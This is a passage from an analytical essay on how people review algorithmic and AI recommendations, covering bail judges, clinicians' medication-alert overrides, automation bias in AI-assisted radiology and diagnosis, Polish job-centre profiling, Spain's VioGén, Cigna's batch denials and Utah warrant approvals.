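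2. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free, which is what would happen if the algorithm released everyone below that cutoff.
3. Repeat this for many cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

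Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Using the same release rate matters because judges may override out of caution or leniency alone, as in Kentucky. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but releases fewer of them has a Δ of zero. Δ is negative if her ranking is better than the algorithm's and positive if it is worse.

Δ was positive for an estimated 90% of the judges. On average, their discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the standard error of that figure is 14 points, so "most judges" is less certain than it sounds. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released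 everyone. (The total number of incidents would still have risen slightly, because more people would have been free.)

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain the differences, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half well.

The override rate did not distinguish the better judges from the worse ones. Both groups overrode about equally often, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on everything the algorithm used. Experience, political affiliation, race, gender and a law degree made no significant difference either. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be among the better judges. (The better group in these comparisons is wider than the 10%. It includes every judge whom the estimates did not show, with at least 90% probability,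 to be worse than the algorithm.)

The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges were stricter with people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which strongly predicts misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that predicts misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges used supervision and drug and alcohol conditions more often. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the worse ones reported giving more weight to race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

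The judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. This was mostly because judges detained more of the people the algorithm recommended releasing. The misconduct rate among those they released barely changed. The worse judges accounted for the drop, with no detectable change among the better ones.

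### Aims other than preventing misconduct

A defender of the judges could object that they had other aims. A judge might release a mother because her children need her, even knowing that the mother may miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem: a decision reveals a judge's prediction only if the prediction was all she cared about.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city doesn't allow such aims. Bail judges may consider facts about a case only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct, and the court explicitly tells them this. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than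 the algorithm. They also split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the worse judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

This is a good answer to the question of whether the judges were doing the job the law gave them. The researchers accept that it doesn't prove the judges were bad at predicting, because a judge could be pursuing a forbidden aim on purpose.

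The legal argument is also harder to apply elsewhere. Under New York law, judges must aim to secure the defendant's return to court, but they must also consider many listed factors, some of which may have no connection with that aim. Sentencing judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with departures from the tool's advice towards leniency, and race was associated with departures towards longer sentences for Black defendants. Compassion for a young offender may be what discretion is meant to allow, but racial bias is not.

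### Showing the score in some cases and withholding it in others

Showing judges the score in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest is the most direct way to find out whether it affects their decisions. The first such trial in a real court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed it. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors. The A2J Lab, a research group that evaluated the trial for the county, based its interim report on decisions from mid-2017 to mid-2018.

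Random assignment also helps with the selective-observation problem. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same share of people who would reoffend if released. If fewer people in one group reoffend after release, the judge must have detained more of the people in that group who would have reoffended. Comparing the groups therefore shows how the score changes the number of mistakes of each kind, even though nobody can identify which defendants the judge detained needlessly.

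The trial covered 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the assessment followed it 70% of the time, but they released people who went on to reoffend, and restricted people who would not have reoffended, about as often as judges who had not seen it. Without the comparison group, people could have cited the same result as evidence of deference (70% agreement) or of independent judgment (30% overrides). The score may still have had a small effect that a trial of this size in one county could miss.

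A later analysis of the trial by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions judges made without it. The tool did worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. Judges in Dane County may therefore have been right not to rely on it, while most of those in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow the algorithm. The two override rates, about 30% and 18%, do not show in which court judges should have followed the algorithm more often.

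Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk assessments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An earlier review of 22 studies found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges over-rely on the tools, which they think should reduce fears of automation bias. That seems right but incomplete. Nobody has shown that judges regularly follow a score against clear evidence in the file, but Kentucky's judges deferred to some recommendations even while they overrode most.

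Frequent overrides are good evidence that judges have real authority over the outcome, but they are not evidence of good judgment. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to a federal judge's findings cited in *Judging Risk*. The federal judge ruled that the county's cash-bail system violated the constitutional right to due process because the judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice, and an appeals court agreed.

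## What do clinicians' responses to alerts and AI readings show?

Hospital doctors override software more often than most bail judges do. In many hospitals, they dismiss more than nine in ten drug warnings from the prescribing system. Researchers can check whether those dismissals were right, because the patient's record shows what happened after the order.

### What triggers a medication alert

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of drug hazards. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. An allergy alert appeared if the record listed an allergy to the drug or its class. An interaction alert appeared if the patient was taking something that might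 react with the drug. A duplicate alert appeared if the patient already had a prescription for the drug or had received it in the past 24 hours, even if doctors normally reorder that drug several times a day.

The alerts opened in a new window when the doctor tried to sign the order. She could click "Override" to place the order anyway or "Erase Order" to cancel it. All the alerts about one drug appeared in the same window, in the same font and colour, and a single order could produce as many as 21 alerts.

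Other systems don't interrupt the doctor. A hospital in Seoul shows its warnings as a line of text beside the order, so a doctor overrides one by leaving the order unchanged. Park and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, noticed that many doctors who changed an order later prescribed the same thing again, so they counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Knight and colleagues could not tell whether doctors in Baltimore who erased an order later placed it again, so even the low acceptance rates from logs like theirs may be too high.

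### Whether the overrides were justified

In a study of outpatients, about two million medication orders produced 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts. Researchers reviewed patients' charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate.

These averages hide a large difference between types of alert. Prescribers overrode alerts about kidney function and allergies at nearly the same rate (78.0% and 77.4%), but the researchers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. If the charts the researchers read were typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 69% of all kidney alerts and about 6% of all allergy alerts.

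Doctors treating inpatients overrode a larger share of alerts. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, they overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs over three years, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate.

In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts in 2016 and 2017. Researchers reviewed 2,448 of these overrides, focusing on frequent and potentially serious alerts, and judged 81.6% appropriate. They also looked for the kind of adverse drug event (an injury from the drug) that each alert had warned about. Patients who received the drug had 16.5 definite or possible events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

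That sixfold difference suggests that the judgments of appropriateness had some validity. But there were only 56 events, and the researchers considered just four definite. Most of the 56 followed appropriate overrides, because those were far more common. An appropriate override can still lead to harm, since doctors sometimes have good reason to accept a risk.

Two clinical pharmacists made these judgments independently, using criteria written in advance for each type of alert. They considered, for example, whether the patient had previously taken the drug without a reaction, what the patient's heart rhythm had been beforehand, and whether the patient was receiving only comfort care. They agreed in 92.1% of cases. If discussion did not settle a disagreement, a physician joined them. Other reviewers, who did not know whether an override had been judged appropriate, decided whether the drug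 had harmed the patient.

High agreement means that the pharmacists applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. A more important limitation for assessing oversight is that the reviewers judged only the decision, not the thinking behind it. They would count overriding an irrelevant alert as appropriate even if the doctor clicked "Override" without reading it.

Results vary so much between hospitals that no single figure can represent medicine as a whole. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys, also found that 29.4%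 of overrides were appropriate, and its prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts. Doctors in Seoul overrode alerts more often but made much better decisions. They overrode 92.9% of the sampled alerts, and Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of their responses appropriate.

### Alert fatigue or irrelevant alerts

Many researchers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop paying attention and dismiss even important ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways this might happen. Doctors may be overloaded by too much work and too many uninformative alerts, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly.

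Other researchers think the alerts are the main problem. If most warnings don't apply to the patient, a doctor who reads every one carefully will still dismiss most of them. An override rate of 95% would then mostly reflect the quality of the software rather than that of the doctor.

Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, tested the fatigue explanation in a large teaching hospital system. Over four days, 461 physicians saw 2,455 alerts. They overrode 95.1% of the drug-interaction alerts and 90.9% of the allergy alerts. If fatigue were the cause, the physicians who saw the most alerts should have overridden the largest share. But the number of alerts a physician saw explained only about 3% of the variation in override rates, which could be due to chance. The average physician saw just 1.3 alerts a day. Bryant and colleagues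 concluded that alert fatigue "does not seem to contribute".

This is decent evidence against overload, but it doesn't rule out fatigue in general. Nearly all the physicians overrode nearly all their alerts, so override rates varied too little to show much effect from the number of alerts. The study also compared physicians with one another over less than a week, so it could not have detected whether the whole staff had stopped paying attention to alerts years before.

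Some evidence, however, is consistent with prescribers becoming desensitised to alerts. In the study of kidney alerts, prescribers who saw 20 or fewer overrode an average of 70%, while the 40 prescribers who saw more than 20 overrode 90.5%. In another study, of allergy alerts, prescribers overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeated ones. Both patterns could also arise without desensitisation. Prescribers who see many kidney alerts may have more patients whose kidney disease they already know about, and a prescriber with a good reason to override an alert the first time usually has the same reason when it repeats.

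Removing alerts is a more direct test of alert fatigue. In January 2014, the hospital in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. The share of orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. If doctors had been too tired of alerts to read them, they should have begun to accept more of the remaining ones, but the share of alert-triggering orders that they erased rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%.

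Knight and colleagues also looked at orders that had triggered just one alert, where it was clear what the doctor was responding to:

| Type of alert | Accepted before the change | Accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Acceptance of duplicate alerts didn't change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The improvement was confined to interaction alerts, where the remaining warnings were more serious on average, so doctors may have accepted more of them without becoming any more attentive. The number of interaction alerts they accepted actually dropped, from 398 to 175 in five months. A manager who watched only the acceptance rate would have seen it nearly double. (Five months may also be too short to undo a habit formed over a decade.)

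The intensive care study is probably the best evidence that an alert's relevance affects how staff respond to it. Staff overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they were not dismissing every alert by reflex. The researchers suggest that staff accepted the alerts about older patients so often because those alerts were the most specific to the patient. Reviewers judged 85.7% of the overrides of these alerts inappropriate, although there were only about 20 such overrides.

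Many of the other alerts were mistaken. When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software issued an alert as if the patient would be taking both. Staff also overrode 99 alerts about an exact match between a recorded allergy and acetaminophen, a common painkiller. In 89 of these, the allergy was to a product that combined acetaminophen with something else, such as the opioid oxycodone.

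Prescribers also seem to accept more alerts when the alerts are chosen carefully. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices where unimportant interaction alerts had been removed, and prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. By contrast, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that two Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medication orders. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and the reviewers often judged their overrides of allergy alerts inappropriate.

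Irrelevance therefore explains most overrides better than fatigue does. But the two explanations are compatible, because years of false alarms can teach people to stop reading. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, describes overriding as a habit that false alarms can create, which then leads clinicians to miss real dangers. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, so there was "no fatigue involved".

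Short review times are consistent with clinicians responding to alerts out of habit, but can't prove it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding drug-interaction and duplicate alerts. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds and 26% in under two. The researchers think many of the fastest responses were automatic, but accept that people may recognise a familiar alert and respond correctly in that time. When Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median time clinicians spent on it fell from ten seconds to six within three months.

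The Seoul study shows that doctors who habitually dismiss every alert might still be right about most of them. Only 28 of the 382 sampled alerts were clinically appropriate. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about the other 354, or 92.7% of the total. The real doctors responded appropriately to 353, so their high score is no evidence that they read the alerts. Park and colleagues classed only 13 alerts as successful, fewer than half of the 28 that deserved attention. They drew their sample from 20 kinds of alert that doctors frequently overrode, so the hospital's alerts as a whole may be better.

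### When an AI misreads a scan

A good AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses is usually right, so the main danger is that doctors will follow its recommendations when they are wrong.

In a Chinese experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order. The researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

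The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but in 132 of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias, and they made up 45.5% of all the errors that clinicians made with the AI.

The effects of right and wrong advice can be separated using the published breakdown of the readings:

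| AI's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians correct without AI | Clinicians correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |

A wrong diagnosis from the AI thus lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about ten percentage points. The 45.5% figure sounds worse partly because it is a share of the errors that remained after the AI had eliminated most of the others. People also change their minds between two readings for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, so some of the 132 changes in the opposite direction were probably due to chance too.

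The clinicians didn't notice the AI's influence. All 20 who were interviewed denied that it had misled them, and one said that its mistakes were obvious. The clinicians' average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan while their accuracy rose, so shorter reviews were compatible with better decisions overall, though the clinicians did worse in the cases that the AI got wrong.

Advice can do much more damage than this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For 12 of the other 40 mammograms, the researchers suggested a wrong category.

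| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too alarming. The study compared readings with right and wrong suggestions, but it included no readings without a suggestion to show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the results directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 errors in 40 cases is a high rate.

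In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI marking suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers (the share they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

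The readers also looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. But in the 14 cases where the AI marked an area as suspicious and there was no cancer, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. They apparently found it easier to reject a false mark than to spot an unmarked cancer, much as training helped Skitka's students with wrong instructions but not with missed events. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten readers and they always used the AI in the second round.

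Time per case did not reveal the problem either. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the same study by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. The marks influenced where readers spent their time, and some of that time went to areas that turned out to be harmless.

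These results don't show that radiologists would do better without AI. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, mentions another study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. It appeared in the same journal and month as the published version of Taib's study. He argues that the two results differ because of who was reading with the AI. A simpler explanation is that Taib and colleagues filled their test with cases the AI got wrong. In the knee experiment, the same people did better with AI overall but worse where the AI was wrong.

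### When a language model gives wrong advice

Language models explain their reasoning in fluent prose, which could make their errors harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional resources.

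Half of the physicians received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients. Looking at the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group then scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

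Physicians who received unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those who received suggestions with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy on the diagnosis each physician considered most likely was 90.5% with unchanged suggestions and 76.1% with planted errors.

The average understates the effect of each error, because the second group received wrong suggestions for only three of the six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of the top diagnosis by about 29 points on the patients they concerned. The physicians still made more errors despite their training, and we don't know whether the training helped, because the trial had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether access to ChatGPT did more good than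 harm. The researchers wrote the wrong suggestions, so the result measures how physicians respond to bad advice and remains relevant as models become more accurate.

### High and low override rates in the same profession

Doctors dismiss most medication alerts and follow most AI readings. The Seoul alerts and the knee scans, where researchers judged both the output and the response, suggest why:

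| | Medication alerts in Seoul | AI diagnoses of knee scans |
|---|---|---|
| Output was right | 7.3% | 90.9% |
| Clinicians overrode it | 92.9% | about 7% to 10% |
| Clinicians responded correctly | 92.4% | 96.4% |

(The last override rate is a range because the published breakdown doesn't show whether clinicians who were wrong along with the AI gave the same wrong answer.)

In both settings, clinicians overrode the output about as often as it was wrong, and they were right more than 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the override rates would think one group was reckless and the other passive.

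The knee study, unlike the Seoul figures, shows how well clinicians distinguished the AI's errors from its correct diagnoses. They reached the right answer in about 67% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and departed from a correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Their catch rate was therefore around 100 times their false override rate, and a ratio of 10 would have been enough for their overrides to improve on an AI this accurate. People can provide valuable oversight while approving more than 90% of what they see, even if they are sometimes misled. The used-car buyers overrode far more often, and their overrides made their decisions worse.

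*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, advises hospitals not to assume that an override means fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. It recommends monitoring how often people override, their reasons, and what happens to patients afterwards.

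## What does near-total acceptance mean in public offices and insurance?

Staff at some public offices and insurers accept AI recommendations even more often than the clinicians who read knee scans do, and there are usually no known correct answers to check their decisions against. Most of what outsiders know about the people who signed off on these decisions comes from the rules for disagreeing with the AI, from interviews and, in one American county, from a software fault.

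### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of the unemployed were assigned profile III, which made them ineligible for most programmes. GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a chapter by the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reports that 38% of job centres had no programme for these people.

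The program only made a recommendation. Tarkowski explains in *Poland* that the counsellor could change the profile before approving it. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. They took this figure from a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to the heads of job centres, so it covers only about the first year. Their own later work puts the share at under 4%.

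They also report that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which can be consistent with the 0.58% rate. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. If each counsellor profiled roughly that many people, 0.58% is about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or about three for each counsellor who ever made one. Counsellors clearly could change the outcome, and many knew how, but it wasn't a regular part of the job.

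The rules and the software discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to type a justification for any change, as caseworkers using IPIC must when they reject a recommendation. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect. Counsellors had little time to reconsider a profile, too. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, and in 2015, 69% took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

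In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. The ministry was worried that people would lie to get better help, so its guidance was about doubting the claimant rather than the program. Claimants would have struggled to point out mistakes themselves, because they couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, had no right of appeal, and could ask for a new profile only if their circumstances had changed.

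*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, sorts the influences on counsellors' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on machines, and neglected these conditions. I think the Polish case supports this, because a tedious form can keep the override rate low even when nobody trusts the computer too much.

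GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. The article is based on a 2015 report that Niklas co-wrote for the Panoptykon Foundation, which used statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

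Counsellors controlled most of the answers, so they could adjust a profile without the log recording a change. The program listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the scoring would have produced. A counsellor who chooses answers to reach a profile she has already decided on will accept the recommendation, and the log will record this as agreement.

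The same thing happens in American courts before the risk score reaches the judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who formally overrides the tool's recommendation must justify the override to the court in writing. Many officers and other pretrial workers told her that they also intervened in ways they knew would change the inputs or the result, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. For example, one risk factor was whether the defendant worked at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he counted off-the-books work because he thought the point was whether the person's time had some structure.

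An acceptance rate can therefore understate how much people influence decisions, but this hidden influence is not necessarily good oversight. Putting every homeless person in profile III meant giving them almost no help, and a reviewer could not have learned from the log that a counsellor had done it.

If 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors' recorded changes corrected at most 12% of the errors. But it's not clear what a "wrong" profile would be. Internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, largely for practical and budgetary reasons. (According to Niklas, the actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%.) The cut-offs were not based on any estimate of who needed which kind of help, so counsellors had no fact to check a profile against.

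In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the law behind the system, and the government stopped using it a year later. The case concerned the legal basis for collecting personal data, and the judges did not decide whether the counsellors' approval was real.

### Spain's risk levels for domestic violence

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent, and the program computes a risk level. For years it had five levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", and the level determined her protection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police discreetly checked on women with the lowest scores from time to time and gave those with the highest an alarm button.

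Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* (2024) reports that officers keep the risk level the system computes in 95% of cases, and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Eticas, which audits algorithms, worked from outside the system because the interior ministry never took up its offer of a free internal audit. It did not measure the 95% itself but credits the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona.

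The most quoted number about VioGén, 95%, is more than a decade old. The police now use a different version, so the number is not a reliable description of what they do today. In January 2025 the government adopted a new protocol, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) describes it as in force that October, together with a system called VioGén-2. The new model removes the "not appreciated" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

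The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch describe officers as able to increase the risk level. If they can only increase it, they can correct the program only when it underestimates the danger. That rule is defensible, because a woman may die if the danger is missed, while excess caution mostly takes up police time. Under such a rule, officers would have added protection in all of the 5% of cases where they changed the level.

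In at least one case, however, officers lowered the risk level. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which Spain's National Court held the interior ministry liable for the poor protection that the Guardia Civil, a national police force, gave a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers changed it to "not appreciated". They used their own authority to depart from the algorithm, as critics of rubber-stamping want, but they did so without making further inquiries.

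The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the algorithm VioGén rated as low-risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. A review of 98 homicides, summarised by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

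The 55 deaths are terrible, but they don't by themselves show that officers should have overridden the program more often. Most women who go to the police get a low score, so many deaths would fall in that group even if the scores ranked danger well. Eticas says 3% of women receive a level of medium or above. If that figure is comparable with the review, this small group accounted for up to 43 of the 98 deaths, and the scores contained much information about who was in danger. To judge the officers, we would need to know what they could have noticed in the 55 cases, and how many other women looked the same on paper and were never attacked again.

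Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether an officer was right to raise a level. A higher level brings protection that may prevent an attack, so a justified override can look unnecessary afterwards. The Star reports that the system as a whole has reduced repeat attacks, but this doesn't show what the officers contributed.

The effect of workload is a more direct reason to doubt that the officers' review was thorough. According to a summary of the audit reposted by the AI Incident Database, officers raised the assessed risk even less often when they felt overworked. A woman's danger doesn't depend on how busy the police station is, so if the summary is accurate, something other than the facts of the case decided some of the reviews.

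Over 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, though the interviews were not a representative sample. Many women are in shock when they make a complaint. If an officer misunderstands an answer and enters the mistake into the program, the score will match the officer's misunderstanding. Eticas recommends that officers add a written justification to the score. If they had to do this for every score, accepting a score would take as much writing as changing it, unlike in Poland.

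### Cigna's batches of denials

The best-known figure from private insurance is even more extreme. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) described a procedure called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Software flagged bills on which Cigna did not consider the treatment acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50.

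At an average of about 1.2 seconds each, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 denials. If reading a patient's file properly takes five minutes, they could have done so for at most one in 250 of those claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures to pay doctors faster, that it is simple sorting technology and not AI, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review takes place after treatment. But a denial after treatment can still leave the patient with the bill. Cigna's point about checking codes is stronger, because a program may well be able to match them accurately without help. That would support the accuracy of the denials but not the claim that a doctor reviewed them, since the doctor's signature would add nothing to the decision.

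ProPublica's figures are strong evidence that the doctors did not respond to the facts of individual cases. They don't show how many of the denials were wrong or whether the rules behind the software were good.

Patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

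### Utah judges and police requests

Some people approve nearly everything even when no computer recommends it, so computers may not be what makes people careless in these cases. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) analysed about 33,000 reviews of warrant applications in Utah. Police there submit requests electronically, and a judge reads them on screen and decides whether there is probable cause for a search. The system records when a judge opens and approves each request, so the researchers had the same kind of log that an office using AI would have.

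The judges approved 93% of the requests on first submission and 98% eventually. Their median review time was three minutes. They opened, reviewed and approved one in ten warrants within 60 seconds.

The judges' 98% approval rate for police requests is higher than the rate reported for Spanish police and not far below the one for Polish counsellors. So a rate in this range cannot by itself show that people are deferring to machines. The judges may be deferring to the police, or the police may have learned what judges require and held back weak requests.

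About 7% of requests failed the first time, but only 2% failed for good, so most of the judges' objections ended in approval after another attempt. Some of the second versions may have contained better evidence, while others may only have been better worded. An office that reported only its final approval rate would hide more than half of its reviewers' objections.

The comparison doesn't excuse Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, too little time for anyone to read a medical file. The Utah judges' median was three minutes, 150 times as long. That may be too short for a complicated warrant, but a judge can read a page or two in that time.

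### A fault in Allegheny County

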